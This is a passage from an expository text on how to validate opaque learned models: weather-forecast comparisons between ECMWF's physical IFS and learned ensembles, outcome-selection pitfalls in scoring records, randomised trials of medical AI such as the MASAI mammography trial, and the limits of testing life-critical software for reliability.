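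Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the sepsis model on its own patients, and the range of thresholds they found strongly supports this. A useful check needs many patients. At a hospital where 4% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients include about 40 cases. If the model catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and halving it would take about 4,000 patients. Small hospitals may need months to collect that many, or may have to pool data with similar hospitals and accept some risk that the patients differ. Still, a hospital needs this check before it sets an alarm threshold, and again whenever Epic changes the model or the hospital changes how it treats sepsis.

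## Weather forecasting, where physical and learned models compete

Weather forecasting allows a nearly controlled comparison of white-box and black-box models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs an explicit physical model and an opaque neural network side by side. Both forecast the same quantities for the same places and times, and their forecasts can be checked against the observed weather within days.

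The physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 km wide and uses the equations of motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. It uses approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has a coarser grid of about 31 km. It computes the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state, then uses that output as its next input, repeating the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe a version with 229 million parameters. It was trained on 38 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and eight years of ECMWF's own more recent estimates. AIFS is about ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy,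 according to Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*.

AIFS still depends on the physical model. An older version of the IFS produced ERA5 by filling the gaps between observations, so the network learned from weather that a physical model had partly calculated. AIFS also starts its forecasts from the same kind of starting state as the IFS, called the analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the analysis combines observations with a short physical forecast. When ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS, the existing AIFS ensemble did worse with the new starting states, so ECMWF upgraded both models on the same day. ECMWF is also testing a learned system that forecasts directly from observations. For now, though, the comparison mostly concerns whether a network can replace the equations that calculate how the weather changes, not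 whether forecasters can do without a physical model.

Both models also produce ensembles, sets of about 50 forecasts that differ because of small changes to the starting state or random noise in the network. If 15 of 50 forecasts show rain, the forecast probability of rain is 30%.

### ECMWF's published scores

ECMWF began operational use of AIFS Single, the single-forecast version of its learned model, in February 2025. The ensemble version followed in July 2025, and version 2 of both in May 2026. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS errors are typically 5% to 15% lower than those of the IFS, ECMWF's physical model, for forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra notice. Lang and Magnusson found improvements of up to 25% for conditions above the surface.

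The learned ensemble was worse for temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa, roughly 16 km up, and for wind speed measured at weather stations. AIFS locates tropical cyclones much better than the IFS but underestimates their strength. Some of its faults look odd to a meteorologist, such as traces of rain in deserts and false cold spells around the Red Sea in forecasts more than a week ahead.

Neither ensemble was more accurate for every extreme event. In April 2025, a storm dropped as much as 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles predicted too little rain, and AIFS underestimated it more, perhaps because of its coarser grid. Two weeks later, AIFS predicted the temperatures of a French heatwave more accurately than the other ensemble.

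### The claim that learned models have a ceiling

A network trained on pendulum swings of up to 2 radians can fail on larger swings, while the equation still holds. Learned weather models might be expected to have the same problem with record-breaking weather, unlike physical models, whose equations of motion still apply above the highest temperature recorded so far.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this worldwide. They studied weather that broke local heat, cold and wind records from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. They compared forecasts from three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with those from HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physical forecast. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too small, and their errors were larger when the weather broke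 the record by more. Zhang, quoted in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, said the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

All three learned models each give a single forecast. GraphCast was trained to minimize squared error, which is lowest in expectation when the forecast is the mean of the possible futures. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained to minimize absolute error, which is lowest in expectation when the forecast is the median. The mean and median are the same when the possible futures are spread symmetrically. Critics of the study argue that even a perfect forecast of this kind will look bad on record-breaking days.

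### Why record days alone mislead

Suppose that on Monday the possible temperatures for Friday follow a bell curve with a mean of 38° and a standard deviation of 2°, and the local record is 40°. The ideal forecast of the mean is 38°, although there is a 16% chance of a record. When the temperature breaks the record, it averages 41.1°, so the forecast is 3.1° too low on average. When the temperature passes 42°, it averages 42.7°, and the forecast is 4.7° too low on average. The average error grows as the record is broken by a wider margin, even though the forecast is ideal and isn't capped.

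Selecting cases by their outcome also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who added 3° to every forecast would have almost no average error on record-hot days, but would be 3° too warm on average across all days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Averaging explains why the learned models' shortfall grew and why they forecast too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes HRES's smaller errors on records to its being a single physical run, which isn't pulled towards the average. But suppose a physical model drew one future at random from the same bell curve. The draw would be independent of what actually happens, so on record days these forecasts would also average 38°, with more scattered errors. The model would forecast records at the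 right frequency but would have a larger squared error on record days than the ideal average.

HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. The learned averages may not have been ideal, or HRES may forecast extremes more readily, which would help on record days and cause false alarms on others. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, report evidence for the second explanation from a parallel test on 2022 weather. HRES forecast records more often than the learned models did, and its errors came mainly from false alarms, while theirs came mainly from misses.

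### Scores that keep every day

A fairer test scores every day but counts only the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by taking the ordinary CRPS formula and leaving out all temperatures below a threshold t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, for z from t upwards.

The evaluator has to set t from past weather, without looking at the outcomes. On a day without a record, the score still penalizes any probability the forecast put above t, so exaggeration no longer helps. In the example, with t = 40°, the honest bell curve around 38° has an expected score of 0.15. Moving the curve up to 41° would raise the expected score to 0.59, which is much worse.

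To score a single forecast fairly in this way, one must first convert it into a set of probabilities. Biegert and colleagues did this using the temperatures that had followed each forecast value at each place, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. The conversion removes constant errors, so a model that always forecasts 2° too low is not penalized for it. On 2020 weather, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time considered.

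This measures how much information the forecasts contained, but a user who took them at face value would have done worse. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the correction to the same data they scored. In their parallel test, all the models started from the same analysis and were scored against it. HRES was best at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. The evidence for single forecasts is therefore less one-sided than either the original claim or the first reply suggests.

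### Learned ensembles on record heat

Ensembles avoid the problem of averages because each member is one possible future. In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google DeepMind's learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble. Since weather services rarely issue raw output, they also included a version of the IFS ensemble corrected with a simple statistical formula fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. They used 2022 temperatures in 351,848 land grid cells and forecasts from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum from 1979 to 2017 for that cell, month and hour.

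| | Raw IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over raw IFS in Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Observed records divided by forecast records, 72 hours ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the learned ensembles, because the Brier score counts false alarms as well as misses. The second row is easier to grasp, but it includes only days when a record fell, so it has the same weakness as the tests Wessel and colleagues criticise. A forecaster could improve that result just by spreading the ensemble members more widely. The corrected IFS ensemble, for example, missed as few records as the learned ensembles but forecast records too often, and its Brier score was worse than theirs.

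The correction adds no meteorology to the physical forecast, yet it removed most of the outright misses. The raw physical ensemble missed so many records largely because its members were too similar, not because the equations can't produce such heat.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of even more extreme weather. It compared four learned ensembles with the physical IFS ensemble on the weather of 2022, two to ten days ahead, using ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021. It then raised the threshold above the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that place and month. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' advantage grew as the threshold rose, though it should have shrunk if they had a ceiling. Their threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble's at the record and 55% to 62%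 better two standard deviations above it.

That result is weaker than it looks. Only 28 combinations of place and time passed the higher threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. Most of the gain came from days without such extreme heat, because the physical ensemble forecast it about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physical ensemble's, though this comparison also selects by outcome and so favours the ensemble that overpredicts extreme heat. Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill, since people stop heeding warnings that are usually wrong, but it is little evidence of how well a model forecasts an unprecedented heatwave that does arrive.

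Cold extremes gave more direct evidence. At two standard deviations beyond the record, all four learned ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on the cases that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on those cases was about half the physical ensemble's (0.38° against 0.74°, where lower is better).

### Wind

The learned models' advantage is less consistent for wind. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with a physical one. In forecasts of record winds two days ahead, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physical one, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, only one of the four still scored better. WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

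The physical model can also forecast ordinary winds better. Kocsis and Baran compared the IFS and AIFS ensembles with wind measurements from 9,246 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The raw AIFS forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the raw IFS forecasts at every lead time from one to 15 days. Both raw ensembles did worse than a forecast made from each station's last 50 measurements.

Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles with formulas fitted to the previous 60 days. After correction, the two performed almost equally well, and with the better of the two correction methods the IFS was clearly ahead mainly in the first four days. The raw difference was therefore mostly local bias, which the difference in grids may partly explain. A cell 31 km wide can contain both a ridge and a valley, while an anemometer stands on one or the other.

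ECMWF's advisory committee reached a different conclusion on wind. According to Haiden and Chevallier, it noted that AIFS forecasts wind speed better than the IFS, especially over Europe, and that its advantage is larger over flat terrain. Lang and Magnusson's station results agree with Kocsis and Baran's. The studies cover different periods and places, so both findings could be right, but the operator of a wind farm on a hill shouldn't rely on the committee's summary.

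### How the reference data change the ranking

Nobody measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid, so evaluators use a reconstruction as the truth, usually ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The two are close on ordinary days but often differ on which temperatures are records, because a small difference can put a temperature above or below the previous record. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in both.

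A model tends to do better when it is scored against the data it learned from. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared single-forecast models on heat and cold records from 2020, predicted two days ahead. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, the source of their training data. HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis, which comes from the physical system behind HRES. Both comparisons used the same forecasts and selected days.

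In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored each model against the data it started from, which was ERA5 for the learned models and the operational analysis for HRES. They also scored all the models against the operational analysis, and HRES still scored best. The 2020 results suggest that a common reference isn't neutral if it comes from one competitor's system.

The ensemble results depend on the reference too. In Wessel and colleagues' test, both learned ensembles had been further trained on the operational analysis, which was also the main reference. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, and the learned ensembles did better at 84 hours. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, when the operational analysis became the reference, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their lead at the heat record itself and regained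 it only at temperatures further beyond the record.

Station measurements provide the closest to an independent test, since neither of DeepMind's models learned from them directly. Against 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physical ensemble's 72 hours ahead and 19% better 84 hours ahead. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. These gains are smaller than those measured on the grid, but they are the best evidence that learned ensembles forecast record heat better, at least in 2022.

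The growing shortfall on heat records, by contrast, can come entirely from the scoring, because an ideal average would show it too. The shortfall is therefore not evidence of a ceiling. The weakness in wind is more likely to come from the models themselves. On days with record winds, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. But those days were also selected by outcome, so the best evidence of a weakness in the models comes from cyclones, where learned ensembles that don't average have the same problem.

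### Cyclones and storms stronger than any in training

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physical IFS ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2 underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts up to several days ahead. Because the test included only storms that became strong, even a well-calibrated forecast would tend to look too weak. The IFS ensemble faced the same selection, though, and its average wind error stayed below 10%.

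The training data may be part of the cause. ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones, and WeatherNext 2's storms were about as strong as ERA5's even after further training on the sharper operational analysis. A model can be limited by its data in this way and still be able to extrapolate.

A test of extrapolation has to control the model's training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues ran such a test on the learned weather model FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data and another after removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, then tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without the stronger storms couldn't forecast Category 5 storms accurately. Versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin still had some skill at forecasting them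 there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other basins.

This is the clearest evidence that a learned weather model can fail beyond its training data. Tests on local records seldom reveal the failure because a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on the whole globe has many such days in its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point about their own results. However, the experiment used an older model that gives a single forecast, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a current ensemble.

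Learned models can be less accurate for storms with unusual paths, as well as for unusually strong ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physical models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

### Checks of physical consistency

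Some forecast errors can be detected without observations. *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing physical, learned and hybrid models, cites learned forecasts with negative rainfall, which is impossible. ECMWF prevents impossible values in version 2 of its AIFS ensemble by limiting the range of some variables, but this doesn't show that the rest of the forecast obeys the physics that rules those values out.

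Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces relationships between variables. Stronger cyclones have faster winds and lower central pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked forecast storms by each quantity and found correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 for the two learned ensembles, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. WeatherNext 2's training scored each variable and location separately, so it did not directly reward the model for getting the combination right. The model's storms were too weak but had roughly the right structure.

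Forecasts can also become less physically consistent as they run. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that learned models best preserve hydrostatic balance, in which the pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above, while the balances involving wind deteriorated over repeated steps as the forecast winds lost energy.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes a more active test. During a 60-day forecast, the experimenters gave a learned model perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, and checked whether its other variables improved too, as they would in the real atmosphere. Two of the four models spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics. The four behaved very differently even though all are learned models of the same atmosphere, so a good result for one is weak evidence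 about another.

These checks can expose a bad model more easily than they can confirm a good one. A network could learn to reproduce the usual relation between wind and pressure from thousands of training examples and still get it wrong for a storm unlike any of them. A meteorologist can see from the IFS's equations which relations must hold for every storm, apart from errors in the numerical methods and the approximate formulas.

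### Forecasts for a changed climate

The ensemble comparisons above used weather between 2021 and 2025, within a few years of the end of the models' training data. That may be enough for daily forecasting, because ECMWF can retrain its model as the climate warms and will find out within days if the scores fall. Someone predicting the weather of 2080 can't yet retrain a model on data from that climate or check its predictions against observations.

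*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) used past data to examine how learned climate models cope with a warming climate, training them on 1979 to 1988 and testing them on 2019 to 2025. In three of four regions, the network designs that coped best with this change also coped best when trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one. Seasonal tests may therefore help developers choose between designs, but they can't show how large the errors will be in a climate warmer than any on record.

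Alternatively, learned models can be tested against a physical climate model's simulation of the future. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes such experiments with learned models that add local detail to coarse climate projections. Models trained only on past conditions can underestimate future change, and adding warmer simulated climates to the training data improves them. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) found that large pretrained models were highly accurate, but their performance changed more in unfamiliar climates than simpler networks' did.

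An experiment of this kind tests the learned model against a future simulated by the physical model. Trust in a learned model that passes therefore still depends on the physical model's equations and on how well they have described the climate so far.

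## Randomised trials of models in use

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Grote and colleagues stress that a person makes the decision, usually weighing the model's prediction alongside other evidence and a first opinion of their own. A doctor may ignore a correct alarm, or act on it and find that treatment makes no difference. Comparing the model's outputs with the truth therefore can't show whether patients do better when their doctors use it. A randomised controlled trial can, because it assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model.

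### Why a coin toss is enough

Without randomisation, comparing patients whose doctors used the model with those whose doctors didn't can be badly misleading. Suppose a hospital has 500 mild cases, of whom 90% recover, and 500 severe ones, of whom 50% recover, and that its model has no effect on recovery. If doctors consult the model for 400 severe cases and 100 mild ones, 58% of those patients recover, compared with 82% of the rest. The model looks harmful only because doctors used it for more severe cases. If coin flips determine which patients doctors use the model for, each group gets about 250 patients of each kind, and about 70% recover in both.

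The general argument has three steps:

1. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome if the staff use the model, and Y(0) the same patient's outcome if they don't. The average benefit is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], but nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient.
2. A coin toss A puts each patient in the model group (A = 1) or the control group (A = 0). The toss doesn't depend on age, illness or anything else about the patient, so A is independent of Y(0) and Y(1).
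3. It follows that E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the benefit, with a margin for chance that shrinks as the groups grow.

The steps of a randomised trial are the same for a neural network, a drug or a change in visiting hours, and researchers can carry them out without knowing why any of these works. They do have to assume that one patient's assignment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. The result is also an average, so it can hide harm to a small group.

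### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe the parallel he drew between drugs and neural networks. Knowledge of drugs often consists of associations between a treatment and an outcome, with little theory and no known mechanism, and the same is true of what a neural network learns. Trials let doctors rely on such drugs anyway, so trials could also let them rely on models. An article quoted in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) makes the same point with paracetamol, whose mechanism has several competing explanations. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency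 argument because it applies the same standard of evidence to models as to other medical interventions.

London also pointed out that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. He didn't extend the argument to fields such as structural engineering, where engineers know the relevant causes well enough to justify a bridge by calculation, much as the derivation justifies the pendulum formula. Causal knowledge in medicine is less complete, so a good trial is often more trustworthy than the theory behind the treatment.

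Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, objects that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. In one example, a validated model recommends a double mastectomy and lists the side effects, but the doctor can't tell the patient why this is better than the alternatives. Holm accepts that the doctor may have good reason to think the model is right. The patient could get much of what she needs from trial results for each treatment, as she would with a drug of unknown mechanism. But the model's ranking of treatments also depends on how it weighs their outcomes, and she may weigh them differently.

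The analogy between models and drugs is weaker when a trial's result is applied elsewhere. A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on local scanners, records and users, as the sepsis model's varying results showed. Ratti and Zuchowski reply that drug trials also validate a drug only at a certain dose, on a certain schedule, and for certain patients and outcomes, and that a doctor then judges whether the next patient fits. They want developers to document the corresponding conditions for a model, including its data, hardware, intended users and purpose. They distinguish a system's reliability where it was built from its reliability in a new setting, which depends on how closely the conditions match.

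This is a fair account of drugs, but neural networks differ in practice. Pharmacologists know from long experience that kidney disease or pregnancy can change what a drug does. A hospital often has no comparable list of what can change a neural network's performance, so it can't easily tell whether its own conditions are close enough to those of the trial.

### The MASAI trial

The largest test of this approach in the sources discussed here is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 opted out. The image archive randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 to one of two procedures. The women didn't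 know which one they got, but the radiologists did.

In the control group, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring up to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest scores for further tests unless the finding was obviously false. The program also marked suspicious spots on images scoring 8 or more, and radiologists were supposed to look at the images themselves before displaying the marks.

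*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
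| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). The false-alarm rate hardly changed. The radiologists' judgement still mattered a great deal, since they recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores.

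The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the new procedure non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

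AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (82 compared with 93). Randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found would probably have gone unnoticed until the next screening or later. Finding them early may have saved some women from more serious disease. Other women may have been overdiagnosed and treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

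The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the AI-supported group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. The lowest-grade cancers that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The higher sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because overdiagnosed cancers raise it too. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Neither analysis compared deaths from breast cancer.

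*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, concludes that MASAI confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future screening. The trial is strong evidence that a programme like Sweden's can save radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence for other programmes, because it tested one piece of software with one manufacturer's X-ray machines, in a country that recalls few women. Even there, the software gave only 7.2% of examinations a score of 10, although its developers had calibrated it to give that score to about a tenth.

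### Right answers that didn't help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source the participant chose.

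| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than the control group on either question. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Neither standard benchmarks nor tests with simulated users had predicted the failure.

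The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Today's best models are well ahead of the three tested and may be better at asking for missing details. Higher scores on medical exam questions wouldn't show that they are, because those questions already contain the kind of facts that these participants failed to pass on.

### Biases that arise after randomisation

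Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but doctors' behaviour afterwards can still distort the result. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, examined the seven completed trials they knew of and found that most had many patients but very few doctors. Five enrolled between four and eight doctors each. If researchers randomly split three senior and three junior doctors into two groups of three, there is a one in ten chance that all the seniors will be in the same group. This matters because experience changes how doctors use a model. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis, AI advice helped less experienced dermatologists considerably and experienced ones only slightly. When experienced dermatologists abandoned a diagnosis they had been confident in, the advice tended to mislead them.

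Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first and then randomising each patient, so that every doctor works both with and without the model. In MASAI, which did something similar, the 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. But radiologists may learn from the program's marks and then read the control images better too, which would make the program's benefit look smaller than it is.

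Doctors who know they are competing with a machine may also try harder. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after a railway worker in American folklore who died racing a steam drill. One colonoscopy trial tried to prevent it by giving the control group a sham AI that drew attention to bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI assistance with sabotage, which exaggerates the benefit and puts patients at risk. They suggest having a human expert in another room produce the control group's alerts, and adding a third group of patients whose doctors get no extra help.

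MASAI's radiologists knew which group's images they were reading, and two of them co-wrote the paper. Pathology reports confirmed each cancer, so the radiologists couldn't have added false diagnoses to the count, but they could have read one group's images more carefully.

Short trials can mislead because doctors are still getting used to the system. They may later ignore it or come to depend on it, and trainees who depend on it may never become experts. In the MASAI trial, the increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the program, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

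Patients can also drop out unevenly. When Google tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 Thai clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for poor quality. A trial that left out such patients would mostly compare people at well-equipped clinics. The MASAI trial avoided this by keeping women in the AI-supported group even when the software failed to process their images, which happened 342 times.

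A model affects health indirectly, through what doctors do with its output, so many trials measure only diagnostic accuracy. AI-assisted colonoscopy, for example, finds more very small polyps, but removing them may do little to prevent cancer. Genin and Grote therefore want trials to measure patients' health and to establish how the model changed doctors' decisions. MASAI came closer to measuring health by counting interval cancers, but it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks, which matters to anyone who wants to use only one of them. Two earlier studies that added AI to screening in other ways found only 4% to 5% more cancers.

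Reporting standards help readers detect some of these problems. Since 2020, researchers following SPIRIT-AI for trial plans and CONSORT-AI for results have been expected to describe the model, its setting, how people interacted with it and the cases where it failed or misled someone. Genin and Grote welcome these standards but note that they don't prescribe how to design a trial, so a badly designed trial can comply with both.

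### When the model changes

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so a hospital that installs a different version can't assume the same results. A software company can release an update at any time, and some models keep learning after release. Repeating the trial for every version would be impractical. MASAI's main result came out almost five years after the first woman took part, and even a trial that looked only for a drop of one detected cancer per 1,000 women would need about 90,000 women in each group.

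It costs less to start by running both versions on stored images from women whose later diagnoses are known. If radiologists respond to the same output in the same way, an update can change results only for women whose output differs. But the gain in MASAI was 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, so an update could eliminate it even if the two versions agreed on 99.8% of women. The comparison therefore has to include the diagnoses of the women on whom the versions disagree. If the update also changes what radiologists see, such as the marks or the scale of the scores, stored images can't show how they will respond, and a new trial is much more likely to be needed. Routine records can reveal later problems, but they usually lack a randomised control group.

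## Operating records and very rare failures

Records of systems in use can cover far more cases than a trial. The MASAI trial included about 106,000 women, while one company's driverless cars had driven 271 million miles by mid-2026. Long records matter most for failures that are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. But some systems need a failure rate so low that nobody could collect a long enough record to confirm it before putting them into use.

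### Ten billion hours of testing

Designers of life-critical systems such as flight controls have worked to targets as low as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to show by testing that a program meets this target:

1. Suppose the program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.
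2. A probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight therefore requires a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average.
3. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. By the 3/n rule for error-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure in T hours would take about 3T hours without a failure.

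The calculation is the same for a conventional program that engineers can read line by line, so opacity doesn't cause this problem. Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that it makes sense to give a conventional program a failure probability, even though a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time, because nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them would cause a failure. They add that engineers can often infer from a mechanical system's failure-free operation in one setting that it will work in a similar one, but usually can't for a digital system.

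Developers often fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Developers can also run separately written versions side by side. If their failures were independent, two versions that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But confirming by experiment that failures are independent at such low rates would take about as much testing as before.

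Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act. If a program handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to reach the same standard in about 1.3 years. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong. After about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, testers can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

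Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993. They also considered other evidence, such as backup systems and good engineering practice, and concluded that all of it combined would often fall several orders of magnitude short of what some real systems required. Society could then use such a system with limited confidence, refuse it, or openly accept a less demanding target.

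Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on this message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought it still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that made other doubts more important, such as whether the software that judges the results misses some failures. Littlewood and Strigini also said that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and denied having fixed it at one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although many readers thought they had. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in ten million, and that of a newer proposed reactor on at most one in a billion.

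### Combining prior confidence with a clean record

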